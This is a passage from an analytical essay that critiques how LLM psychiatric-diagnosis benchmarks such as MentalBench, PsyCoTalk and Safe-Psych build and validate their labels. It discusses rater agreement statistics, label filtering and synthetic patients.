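| Tie-breaker | The same four | Some manic symptoms, but never a manic or hypomanic episode | Major depression |

The four symptoms are low mood, agitation or slowing down, guilt, and thoughts of death, but the graph requires five. The developers shortened the self-reports because real patients tend to mention only what bothers them most.

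The program then matches each seed with five invented patients, each with an age, sex, job and marital status, and three LLMs each write a case for every combination. Each seed produces 15 cases, so the 1,650 seeds produce all 24,750 cases. Except in the two-answer cases, the LLM's instructions include the correct diagnosis and a rule against naming it.

### One case of each kind

The published chart case describes a 29-year-old sound engineer whose life has been deteriorating for 14 months. For the last four months, he has heard voices and believed he has extraordinary abilities. He sometimes holds a posture against gravity, and he now does little on his own initiative. The label is schizophrenia, and the case meets the DSM-5's requirements for symptoms and duration.

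In the self-report, a patient tells the doctor that things have felt wrong for two months. The patient sees cars belonging to a former employer and an ex-wife everywhere, hears whispers, and constantly tastes metal. The label is again schizophrenia, but the DSM-5 requires signs of illness for at least six months. Two months of these symptoms would fit schizophreniform disorder, which is not one of the benchmark's 23 disorders.

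One of the two-answer cases describes a married patient who is sure that a colleague is sending secret signs of love, and who sometimes feels insects crawling under the skin. The correct answer is both schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The seed included a traumatic event, but the finished text doesn't mention one, and nothing else in it suggests PTSD. A model that answered only "schizophrenia" would still get no credit.

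The tie-breaker cases include a well-matched pair about a nurse with low mood, strange beliefs and a smell of decay that nobody else notices. In one version, the sadness comes and goes but the beliefs and the smell are there every day, so the label is schizophrenia. In the other, the beliefs and the smell disappear on the nurse's rare good days, so the label is major depression with psychotic features. The two texts differ on the point that the DSM-5 uses to separate the disorders, so the pair is a good test of whether a model can apply the rule. However, the nurse in the schizophrenia version says it all started about two months ago, which is too short a duration for that diagnosis.

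All four published first-person cases with schizophrenia as a correct answer last about two months. The seeds may have specified a longer illness that the LLMs left out. The two-answer cases have a deeper problem, because the LLM is instructed to write a patient who "LACKS definitive criteria for either" disorder and to make a definitive diagnosis impossible. In one of these cases, a restaurant worker has worried about everything for three or four months. The correct answers are generalised anxiety disorder, which requires six months, and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), although the text describes no compulsions and no fixed obsession.

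### What the two experts checked

The psychiatrist and the psychologist who had worked on the graph also rated 220 finished cases from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.94 and 4.91 for natural language, 4.83 and 4.87 for clinical realism, and 4.70 and 4.36 for diagnostic validity, meaning whether the case supported the intended diagnosis and ruled out the wrong options. Both experts could see the intended diagnosis, so they were verifying it. MentalBench reports no kappa and no diagnoses made without the label.

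The ratings do not seem to be based on counting symptoms. A score of 1, the lowest, meant that a case "does not meet diagnostic criteria", and the developers describe the self-report seeds as falling below diagnostic thresholds. Yet the psychiatrist's average for the 23 self-reports was 4.91, which means the psychiatrist took off only two points in total and cannot have given any case a 1. The psychiatrist probably judged whether the intended diagnosis was the most natural reading of each case, which is sensible but different from judging whether the patient meets the criteria.

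The scale was also lenient. A score of 3 meant that the case was "closer to another disorder", but the developers still treat such cases as valid. Two-answer cases averaged 4.20 and 4.02 and made up most of the cases that scored 3.

The experts did improve the benchmark by rewriting self-report seeds that combined symptoms in unlikely ways, and a psychiatrist advised on removing answer options too close to the correct one. In the chart and self-report cases, for instance, a model never has to choose between PTSD and acute stress disorder. Both changes made the labels easier to defend, but they also removed unusual patients and difficult distinctions.

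They missed some mistakes, at least in the published appendix. The entry for generalised worry describes it as recurring thoughts such as "I want to die", apparently copied from the entry for suicidal thoughts. The entry that separates major depression from adjustment disorder gives a history of mania as the key difference, but a history of mania doesn't distinguish the two.

### The scores

The table shows accuracy for four of the 22 models that the developers tested, none of them newer than 2025. A response counted as correct only if it gave exactly the right set of answers.

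| Model | Chart | Self-report | Two-answer | Tie-breaker | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% | 33.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B did far better on the two-answer cases. Qwen3-8B tended to choose several diagnoses whether or not the case called for them, which helped it on those cases but sharply lowered its score on the tie-breakers. The developers conclude that models cannot judge how firmly to commit to a diagnosis.

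The wording of the question may partly explain the low scores. The developers told models to decide whether a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses "are correct", and they wanted both answers because both remained possible. A doctor would probably take the question to be about whether the patient might have two disorders at once, but the DSM-5 doesn't allow both major depression and bipolar I disorder, because a manic episode rules out major depression. All the models tested did well on the tie-breakers when told to choose only one diagnosis, so the low scores seem to understate how well they can apply the rules.

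Some answers marked wrong may fit the DSM-5 better than the labels do. Models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder, which the graph separates by whether a patient who has been through a stressful event meets the full criteria for depression. But the tie-breakers start from shortened profiles, so a patient might have only four symptoms after losing a job, one fewer than major depression requires. "Adjustment disorder" is then a reasonable answer even when the label is major depression.

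### PsyCoTalk and its forerunners

Other researchers have written whole conversations to fit a patient profile. For *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a chatbot collected symptom profiles from 478 volunteers, and crowd workers then played doctor and patient. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists gave a diagnosis for each conversation after seeing both the profile and the dialogue. The researchers kept 1,339 of 4,428 conversations, selecting mainly for length and quality. They warn that the crowd workers' words are not a sufficient basis for classifying depression.

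MDD-5k used language models instead of actors. According to *Long Term Memory* (2024), its developers generated 5,000 conversations from patient cases, and the dataset outperformed others in their human evaluation.

*From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PsyCoTalk, a set of Chinese dialogues in which patients have two or three disorders at once. The patients are based on Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with some combination of depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers started with 1,213 users in six combinations and dropped those who had written too little about their symptoms or whose symptoms did not fit their stated diagnoses, which left 502. A language model turned these users' posts into medical records. Eight psychiatrists commented on samples, but the diagnoses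 still came from what the users had said about themselves online.

Language models then played the doctor and the patient. The doctor agent followed a flow chart with more than 130 steps, based on a standard structured interview for the DSM-5. If the patient reported at least five depressive symptoms, for example, the interview moved on to questions about impairment, physical illness and drug use.

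At first the patient agents said "yes" to almost every symptom. Wan and colleagues fixed this by having them say "no" whenever a symptom was missing from the record or contradicted the provisional diagnosis. This made the patients more consistent, but it also removed a common source of difficulty. A real patient with depression and anxiety might mention a week of hardly needing sleep, which would make a doctor consider bipolar disorder, but the simulated patient would have to deny that symptom.

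### Filtering on the label

The interviews produced about 5,000 dialogues. Wan and colleagues kept 3,000 whose final diagnosis matched one of the six combinations. This makes sense for a collection meant to illustrate combined disorders, but any later measure of agreement would cover only dialogues already selected for a matching diagnosis.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a program assigns one of six labels at random to each of 6,000 blank pages, and a second program guesses the labels. The two will match on about 1,000 pages. If we keep only those pages, agreement is perfect and kappa is 1, even though the pages contain nothing to diagnose.

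PsyCoTalk's filter was looser than this, because a dialogue could pass if it ended in any of the six combinations, even if that differed from the patient's record. In a separate test, the interview system reproduced the record's diagnoses exactly in 31% of cases. If that figure covers all of the roughly 5,000 dialogues, about 1,550 matched their records, and nearly half of the 3,000 that passed the filter did not. If it covers only those 3,000, more than two-thirds of them did not match.

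Even a loose filter can raise agreement by removing difficult cases. Choosing patients with clear-cut cases may have had this effect in the DSM-III trials. PsyCoTalk's filter removed interviews that ended in one disorder, no disorder or an unlisted combination, and many of the patients in those interviews may have been close to a diagnostic threshold.

Limiting the patients to six combinations also makes the labels easier to guess. Depression appears in 447 of the 502 records. The table compares the interview system's F1 scores with those of a program that diagnoses every patient with every disorder, assuming the test had the same mix of diagnoses as the records.

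| Disorder | Share of records | Interview system | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Anxiety | 72% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ADHD | 44% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Bipolar disorder | 28% | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The system did better than this program only for ADHD. A program that gave everyone "depression and anxiety" would match 28% of the records exactly, compared with 31% for the system. A better interviewer might get better results with the same patients, but these results give little reason to think that the dialogues reveal which diagnoses the Reddit users had reported.

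### Why verification is weaker than blind labelling

Wan and colleagues write that psychiatrists confirmed the "diagnostic validity" of the dialogues. Five psychiatrists rated 50 of them on six qualities, with average scores from 6.67 (resemblance to a real consultation) to 8.24 (the patient's responsiveness). The quality closest to diagnosis was whether the doctor had brought out all the necessary symptoms, but nobody asked the psychiatrists to diagnose the patients.

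The same psychiatrists also judged whether short excerpts came from real consultations. Real excerpts scored 6 out of 10, PsyCoTalk 5, D4 4 and MDD-5k 1. PsyCoTalk's language is evidently quite convincing, but a convincing conversation can still be labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

MentalBench's experts did consider the diagnosis, but they were asked only whether a case supported a given label, which is an easier test than asking them for a diagnosis. In the first case from Boberg's study, 37% of doctors chose schizophrenia, the reference diagnosis, and 41% chose OCD. If we had shown the same doctors this case labelled "schizophrenia", those who chose OCD might well have rated it 4 out of 5, which on MentalBench's scale means that the case mostly fits but "could still be interpreted as another disorder". If they all did, 78% of doctors would have approved a label that only 37% chose themselves.

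Seeing the label may also change what the checker notices. Rosenhan's second experiment is suggestive, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many impostors the staff would have suspected without the warning. Benchmark developers could test this by randomly assigning psychiatrists to see the intended label, a plausible wrong label or no label. If psychiatrists approved the wrong labels nearly as often as the intended ones, their approval would be very weak evidence that a label was correct. Neither MentalBench nor PsyCoTalk reports such a comparison, although MentalBench's graph could easily supply plausible wrong labels.

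Blind labelling would not remove every problem, because the developers had the cases written to display particular symptoms. If an LLM turns a list of symptoms into a story and a psychiatrist recovers the diagnosis, this shows that the story preserved the list. That is worth checking, and it would probably have exposed the PTSD case with no trauma. But agreement would probably be higher than with real patients, whose accounts contain irrelevant and misleading details. A psychiatrist with a recently divorced patient has to work out whether the divorce contributed to her symptoms. MentalBench's charts sometimes rule out such explanations in advance. One chart includes a note that neither the patient's job nor her marital status coincided with the start of her symptoms, because the instructions told the LLM not to let these facts look like causes.

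Artificial cases can still be good enough for some purposes. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (2025) distinguishes whether a dataset is real from whether it is sufficient for a given use. For example, invented patients may be enough to test whether a model follows rules.

### If the manual defines the disorder

A defender of these benchmarks can go further and take the constitutive view, which Kendler rejects, that having major depression just means meeting the criteria for it. On that view, benchmark cases that meet the criteria would be correctly labeled by definition, and no family studies or follow-up would be needed.

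Tax law alone determines how much tax people owe, so an exam about invented taxpayers can have perfectly correct answers.

But if meeting the rules is all there is to having a disorder, as the constitutive view holds, the labels have to follow the rules exactly. The sound engineer's label does, but the label on the depression self-report does not, because four symptoms are not enough for major depression. This patient was made from a seed with only four symptoms, so the developers can't defend the label by saying that the patient probably has a fifth, as they could reasonably say of a real patient. And on the constitutive view, there is no underlying condition that the patient could have without meeting the rules.

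Taken strictly, the defence clearly covers only the chart cases, which make up 7% of MentalBench. It also covers any other cases that still meet the criteria after the developers shortened them. Even the charts follow a simplified manual. MentalBench's published entry for major depression has no additional requirements, whereas under the DSM-5 clinicians must rule out drugs and physical illness as causes. PsyCoTalk's interview includes questions about both. On the constitutive view, however, the diagnosis reached by applying the criteria in that interview would take precedence over the one the Reddit user reported, and the two usually differed.

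The consultant's self-report also shows why revisions to the criteria are awkward for the constitutive view. Two months of symptoms would probably have met Spitzer's 1970s criteria for schizophrenia but do not meet the DSM-5 criteria. If each set of criteria defines its own disorder, neither can be wrong about the consultant.

On MentalBench, the best models of 2025 matched about 94% of the chart labels, which is good evidence that they could apply DSM-5 rules to a complete and orderly summary. A clinic could use that skill to check whether a doctor's notes support the recorded diagnosis.

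The models may still be unable to detect depression in a person, even if depression is nothing more than meeting the criteria. Someone has to find out whether the patient meets them by asking about guilt, working out whether "always tired" means every day, and noticing that he is playing down his drinking. MentalBench warns against treating its scores as evidence of clinical reliability.

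## Safe-Psych: real hospital notes relabelled by psychiatrists

Safe-Psych comes closer to blind labelling than LingxiDiagBench, MentalBench or PsyCoTalk. Its 1,048 notes describe real patients of a psychiatric hospital in Sibiu, Romania, between 2010 and 2025. Two psychiatrists read each note independently, decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, gave one. A third psychiatrist settled their disagreements.

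The 2026 benchmark mainly tests whether models can recognise when they have too little information for a diagnosis. A model can give a diagnosis, ask for more information or decline to answer. Safe-Psych treats diagnostic accuracy as a secondary result and warns that disagreement between the psychiatrists adds some noise to it.

### Labels for notes rather than patients

Safe-Psych does not use the hospital's own diagnoses as the correct answers. A doctor on a ward can talk to a patient several times, phone the family and see whether a drug works, and may not write all of it down. It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for missing a diagnosis that depended on something left out of the note. A hospital also normally has to record a code for every admission, so its codes cannot show which notes leave the diagnosis open.

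Relabelling the notes changed what the labels mean. Suppose a woman is admitted with depression, and her brother tells the ward doctor that she had a manic episode two years ago. The doctor diagnoses bipolar disorder but forgets to write down what the brother said. Two psychiatrists who read the note will probably diagnose depression, which the note supports, even though she has bipolar disorder.

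The notes also contain the ward doctor's interpretations. One published example concerns an agitated woman who came in as an emergency. The note lists delusions of persecution and hallucinations "inferred from observed behaviour", but it doesn't describe the behaviour, so a psychiatrist reading it can't check whether she was hallucinating or shouting at a real person. Two readers may therefore agree that she was psychotic mainly because the ward doctor had already decided she was, even with the hospital's code removed from the note.

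### Did the note contain enough information?

The two psychiatrists gave the same answer to this question for 90.4% of the notes. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.593 by kappa but 0.874 by AC1, an alternative that Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first figure is "moderate" and the second is "almost perfect".

The two measures differ so much because one answer was far more common than the other. Working backwards from the three published figures gives approximate counts:

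| Answers from the two psychiatrists | Notes |
|---|---|
| Both said the note was sufficient | 854 |
| Both said it was insufficient | 93 |
| They disagreed | 101 |

On average, each psychiatrist found 86.3% of the notes sufficient. If they had given answers in that proportion without reading anything, both would have said "sufficient" for 74.5% of the notes and "insufficient" for 1.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.764, which leaves little room for improvement:

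kappa = (0.904 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.593

AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about most cases and flip a coin for the rest, and that lopsided answers are a sign of few coin flips. If *q* is the average share of "sufficient" answers, his estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.236 here:

AC1 = (0.904 − 0.236) / (1 − 0.236) = 0.874

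*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, argues for AC1 using interviews for personality disorders in Thailand. Two interviewers agreed on whether 17 of 19 patients (89%) had antisocial personality disorder, but only one patient received the diagnosis from both. Kappa was 0.441 and AC1 was 0.870. Kappa does seem too low for that much agreement, and with so few positive cases it was also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.33. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

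Vach and Gerke (2023), however, point out in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. For a given level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one answer becomes more common, even though that makes agreement easier. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible with those proportions. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke conclude that Landis and Koch's labels, which were written for kappa, should not be applied to AC1.

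Their objection matters for Safe-Psych because two psychiatrists who answered at random, each saying "sufficient" 86.3% of the time, would get an AC1 of 0.69. The real psychiatrists did much better, at 0.874, but that is less impressive than it would be if random answering scored zero.

Kappa's defenders accept that it drops when nearly all the cases are alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes Kraemer, later of the DSM-5 task force, and her colleagues as saying that high reliability is very difficult to achieve in "a very homogeneous population". They think a low kappa correctly shows that the raters had trouble telling the few unusual cases from the rest. The counts for Safe-Psych support this view. One psychiatrist called a note insufficient about 65% of the time when the other did, and about 6% of the time when the other found it sufficient. Kappa is the difference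 between these percentages, 0.59. Safe-Psych is meant to test whether models recognise insufficient notes, so kappa is the more relevant of the two measures, and 1,048 notes are enough to make it fairly stable.

The third psychiatrist's decisions also affect the scores. About 9% of the notes, or roughly 95, have the final label "insufficient". The first two psychiatrists had already agreed that about 93 notes were insufficient, so the third seems to have judged nearly all the disputed notes sufficient. The "insufficient" labels are therefore quite secure, but about one in ten "sufficient" labels contradict the judgement of one of the first two psychiatrists. A model that declines to diagnose one of those patients loses credit even though one psychiatrist also found the note insufficient.

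### Did they give the same diagnosis?

The developers report agreement on the diagnosis at three levels, counting only the notes that both psychiatrists found sufficient. The last column of the table is an estimate that adds the 101 disputed notes as disagreements.

| Level | Example | Both found the note sufficient | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | F32.1, moderate depressive episode | 79.9% | about 71% |
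| Category | F32, depressive episode | 81.0% | about 72% |
| Group | F30–F39, mood disorders | 89.5% | about 80% |

The first set of figures is a reasonable measure of agreement, since psychiatrists can't agree on a diagnosis if one of them declines to make one. But the second set is more useful for estimating how often a second psychiatrist would confirm a diagnosis. It covers all 1,048 notes, and both psychiatrists gave the same full code for about 65% of them.

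The selection of notes probably raised agreement further. The developers began with more than 100,000 notes and excluded admissions whose discharge diagnosis was inconsistent with the one on arrival, because a mismatch might reflect drug use or a coding problem. It might also mean that the doctors changed their minds, and two psychiatrists would likely disagree about those patients. So the hospital's diagnoses helped determine which patients are in the benchmark, although they did not supply the labels. A diagnosis may also have stayed the same only because nobody reconsidered it.

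After several other exclusions, the developers had about 6,000 notes that mentioned both a psychiatric examination and a psychological assessment. They sorted these by length and took the first 1,100, presumably the longest, then dropped several that might have identified a patient. Long notes with test results are easier to diagnose from than short ones. Choosing them is sensible for a benchmark, but the 79.9% agreement on them is a poor estimate of agreement on an average note from this hospital.

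Agreement also varied a great deal by diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the developers took the notes that at least one psychiatrist had labelled with it and calculated the share that both had labelled that way.

| Diagnosis | Both psychiatrists gave it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent depression, current episode moderate | 92.4% |
| Moderate depressive episode | 91.4% |
| Paranoid schizophrenia | 69.3% |
| Unspecified dementia | 62.8% |
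| Unspecified organic personality and behavioural disorder | 39.1% |
| Acute and transient psychotic disorder, unspecified | 36.7% |

This is almost the reverse of the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians agreed well on dementia and poorly on depression. A share of 92.4% means that when one psychiatrist diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, the other did too about 96% of the time. In Houston, a second clinician had about a 52% chance of confirming a diagnosis of major depression.

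The Romanian psychiatrists were not necessarily better at recognising depression than the clinicians in Houston, because they read the same text, while the Houston clinicians held separate interviews. Many notes also include scores on depression scales, which make it easy to grade an episode as moderate or severe. That may be why the psychiatrists nearly always chose the same full code once they had agreed on the category. The developers add that the psychiatrists came from the same institutional and geographic setting as the notes, so they may share local habits with the clinicians who wrote them, just as psychiatrists in New York and in London once had their own.

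### How the models did

The table shows four of the models tested, all from early 2026 or before. Each model read the complete note and was allowed to decline to give a diagnosis. Accuracy covers only the notes that a model diagnosed, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-32B | Mistral-3.1-24B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient notes it diagnosed anyway | 70% | 69% | 24% | 92% |
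| Sufficient notes it declined to diagnose | 14% | 21% | 58% | 5% |
| Full code correct | 41% | 25% | 37% | 15% |
| Category correct | 60% | 48% | 54% | 41% |
| Group correct | 86% | 79% | 88% | 75% |

Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Mistral did so much less often, but it also gave no diagnosis for more than half of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Leaving patients undiagnosed may also have raised its accuracy figures. Mistral has the highest score for the broad group, but if the notes it skipped were the harder ones, it was scored on an easier set than GPT-5.4 was.

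GPT-5.4 scored 86% for the group, close to the 89.5% agreement between the psychiatrists, though the two figures cover slightly different notes. For the full code it scored 41%, far below the psychiatrists' 79.9%. When it chose the right category, it got the full code right only about two-thirds of the time. It may be bad at grading severity, or it may lack information about how psychiatrists in Sibiu use the codes. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and only poor severity grading would be a clinical weakness.

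In another test, the models received the note in stages, first the symptoms on arrival, then the history and the examinations. They often gave a diagnosis before the point where the psychiatrists judged the information sufficient, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those made at that point. If anything, the test was lenient, because the psychiatrists marked that point after reading the whole note, and hindsight may have made the early symptoms look more conclusive than they were.

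Models were also less accurate on notes where the two psychiatrists had disagreed, especially for the full code. The developers suggest that some of the models' errors reflect ambiguous cases. Part of the gap could also come from the labels. The label on a disputed note depends on the third psychiatrist's opinion, which even a good model would not necessarily match. In either case, a developer could raise every model's score by deleting the disputed notes, without improving the models.

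### MentalDx Bench and the patients left out

MentalDx Bench, the set of 712 real records introduced in *MentalSeek-Dx*, has a better agreement figure than Safe-Psych. Two senior psychiatrists labelled each record independently using the ICD-11, and kappa was above 0.8. But the developers had excluded records with incomplete examinations, ambiguous conclusions or more than one disorder, partly "to ensure label clarity".

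In *MentalHospital* (2026), another benchmark built from real records, 308 of the 1,193 cases (26%) have more than one disorder, which gives some idea of how many patients the last of these rules can remove. Suppose, using invented rates, that two psychiatrists give the same answer for 85% of patients with one disorder and 45% of patients with several. They would agree on about 75% of the whole set, and dropping the patients with several disorders would raise agreement to 85%. Leaving out incomplete and ambiguous records as well would probably raise it further.

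These exclusions make practical sense because marking a model wrong is uninformative when nobody can say what the right answer is, and a clean set can show whether a model handles straightforward cases. However, the results then apply only to those cases, and a clinic doesn't know in advance which of its new patients will be straightforward. Safe-Psych handles unclear cases better by keeping the notes that its psychiatrists found insufficient and treating declining to answer as correct. It has only about 95 such notes, though, so the scores on them are less certain.

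Models made many errors even on the clean records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right one of 16 broad categories for 80.8% of the patients and the right one of 76 disorders for 59.7%. The developers' own 14-billion-parameter model reached 84.0% and 70.1%. They had trained it on 15,000 other real cases. A language model had labelled each case and then rewritten it to fit the label, removing symptoms that didn't belong to the chosen disorder. This rewriting left the training records closer to MentalBench's cases than to hospital notes.

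### What became of the patients

The patients in Safe-Psych were still ill after their notes ended. Some will have returned to the hospital with the same diagnosis and others with a different one, and some will have recovered on a drug whose effect suggests what was wrong.

Little of this evidence is available to anyone using the benchmark. To protect the patients, the hospital removed their names and gave the researchers no key for tracing them. The researchers then removed exact dates, the patients' own words and mentions of particular relatives, such as a mother or sister. These steps were reasonable, but they make it impossible to look up later admissions and may have removed details of illness in the family. The hospital still has the original records, which cover fifteen years, so its staff could check how many patients labelled with a depressive episode were later admitted with mania,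 and release only the totals.

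## Tests of a label that go beyond agreement

Few benchmark builders find out what later happened to the patients in their data, and many offer no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of validity for just over half of the 445 LLM benchmarks they reviewed, but their standard was lenient. A benchmark could meet it if its builders suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks were compared with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. These figures are approximate because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a version of kappa.

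### Blind labels, disorder by disorder

At a minimum, benchmark builders should have clinicians diagnose the cases blind and publish their agreement for each disorder, as Safe-Psych did. An overall figure can hide large differences between disorders.

In *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects patient outcomes, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) show that even blind agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Their example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers. OpenAI compared these grades with clinicians' and concluded that GPT-4.1 had reached "clinician-level agreement". In 5,105 cases, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians all judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

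| GPT-4.1 | The two clinicians | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 |
| Yes | Split | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 |
| No | Both yes | 221 |
| No | Split | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and the two clinicians all gave the same judgement on 3,380 answers, or 66.2%. If all three were right about those answers and GPT-4.1 was wrong about the rest, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. But the same judgements are also consistent with GPT-4.1 being right every time, which would make the clinicians 78.5% accurate. GPT-4.1's accuracy could also be below 66.2%, because all three could have made the same mistake on some answers.

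Both extremes are unlikely. The first requires GPT-4.1 to be wrong whenever even one clinician disagreed with it, including on all 1,258 answers where the clinicians disagreed with each other. But the table doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 judges facts better or worse than a clinician. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the answers against evidence that came from neither GPT-4.1 nor the clinicians.

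### What training the raters adds

If clinicians disagree, a benchmark builder can train them to use a shared scoring rubric. This seems to have worked well in one 2026 study and hardly at all in another.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together. Their agreement was still poor on all eight qualities, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295. This statistic estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Some of the largest disagreements were over hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

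The disagreements reflected different standards. One psychiatrist gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be providing therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores would produce a 3, which reflects neither standard.

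Raters agreed far more often in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots handle simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians each rated five practice transcripts and received individual feedback that explained the expected answers. In the main study, pairs of clinicians gave identical answers to 89.4% of the questions.

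Training may explain only part of the difference. Most of K-Bench's questions ask whether the chatbot did a particular thing, which is easier to judge than how empathetic it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The 89.4% is also not corrected for chance, and on some questions nearly every answer may have been the same. Clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time about the chatbots' clinical judgement, on which the models averaged 99.8 out of 100. Two raters who each said "yes" at random 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of the questions. When the clinicians rated suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent, they agreed only 65.7% of the time.

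K-Bench uses GPT-4o to score most conversations. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the questions, and it seems to have been about as consistent as an individual clinician. Two clinicians who each matched the consensus 94.2% of the time, with unrelated errors, would match each other about 89% of the time, almost exactly as often as the real clinicians did. Vowels and colleagues conclude from the 94.2% figure that GPT-4o applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did, but a rater should match a consensus more often than a single colleague, because a consensus removes many individual errors.

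Training is useful when raters have misunderstood a question, but it would raise agreement just as well whether they all learned the strict rule about AI reminders or the lenient one. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures whether a conversation follows the rubric, not whether the user seeks help or gets better. To find out which rule is better, researchers could train two groups of raters on different rubrics and compare how well each group's ratings predict what happens to real users.

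### Simulated patients compared with people

When the cases are synthetic, researchers can check whether the simulated patients talk like people. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations of depressed patients with conversations between people. Seven language models produced the simulations, each using two methods.

The simulated patients talked far too much, averaging between 64 and 319 words per message, depending on the model and method, while the people averaged 18. They also recovered too quickly. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were still describing their problems without much reflection, but most simulated patients had moved on by about the third turn and soon sounded positive. The people differed more from one another and often said something emotionally neutral, which the simulated patients almost never did.

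These measurements show a builder what to fix, such as patients who use ten times too many words. That makes them more informative than the ratings in LingxiDiagBench, where language models judged simulated patients to be more realistic than real ones. Hoang and colleagues also asked 20 mental health professionals, in groups of five, which of two simulated conversations sounded more like a real patient. Kappa between the groups' majority choices and PSI-Bench's ranking was 0.82, although the pairs came from simulators at least four places apart in that ranking. Agreement among the individual professionals was only 0.43.

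The main weakness is that the people were actors and crowd workers, because real therapy recordings are hard to obtain. K-Bench compared its simulated patients with real users, using 50 conversations between users and a chatbot called Amanda. But the studies that produced those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so K-Bench could compare them only with simulated patients who were not at risk, and it has not shown that its simulated suicidal patients talk like suicidal people.

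### Convergence and divergence

A depression label should correlate more strongly with other measures of depression (convergence) than with measures of other conditions (divergence). Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, tested a language-based measure in this way. Participants described their mental health in their own words, and a statistical model used the answers to estimate how much support each person needed, from none to help in a possible crisis. In 212 people whose data were not used to build the model, its estimates had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 with questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts.

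That is a good result for a measure of general need, which should rise with all four problems, but it would be a poor one for a depression label. If a model's ratings of depression correlated 0.75 with a depression questionnaire and 0.74 with an anxiety questionnaire, the simplest explanation would be that the model was measuring distress. Even a clear difference between the two correlations would need careful interpretation, because the nine questions in the depression questionnaire that Wiebel and colleagues used are based on the DSM criteria, as are many labels.

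Kearns proposes using latent factor models to look for convergence and divergence among benchmarks. These models explain the scores of many LLMs on many tests in terms of a few hidden abilities. For example, if LLMs that did well on one depression benchmark also did well on others, and general reading ability could not explain this, the benchmarks would appear to measure something in common.

Larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" that an ordinary factor model finds is often just model size. Kearns instead treats size as one cause of a model's abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, as the causes of its scores. On results from a public leaderboard of language models, this method removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size and predicted scores on held-out tests better than existing methods did.

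Those were general tests of reasoning and language. To work in psychiatry, the method would need many models and several benchmarks per disorder. It would also be poor at detecting an error that the benchmarks share. If every depression benchmark took its labels from clinicians who followed the same manual, the hidden ability could be skill at applying the manual.

### Classifiers that met real patients

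A more demanding test is to see whether a model trained on one kind of label still works on patients diagnosed in another way. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, did this before the current generation of LLMs existed. Researchers who wanted to detect mental illness from social media rarely had access to patients, so they used substitutes for a diagnosis, known as proxy labels. Ernala and colleagues built a classifier for schizophrenia from each of three common ones:

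- 861 people who followed the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation
- 412 people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with schizophrenia
- 153 people whose tweets about their diagnosis clinicians had judged to be genuine

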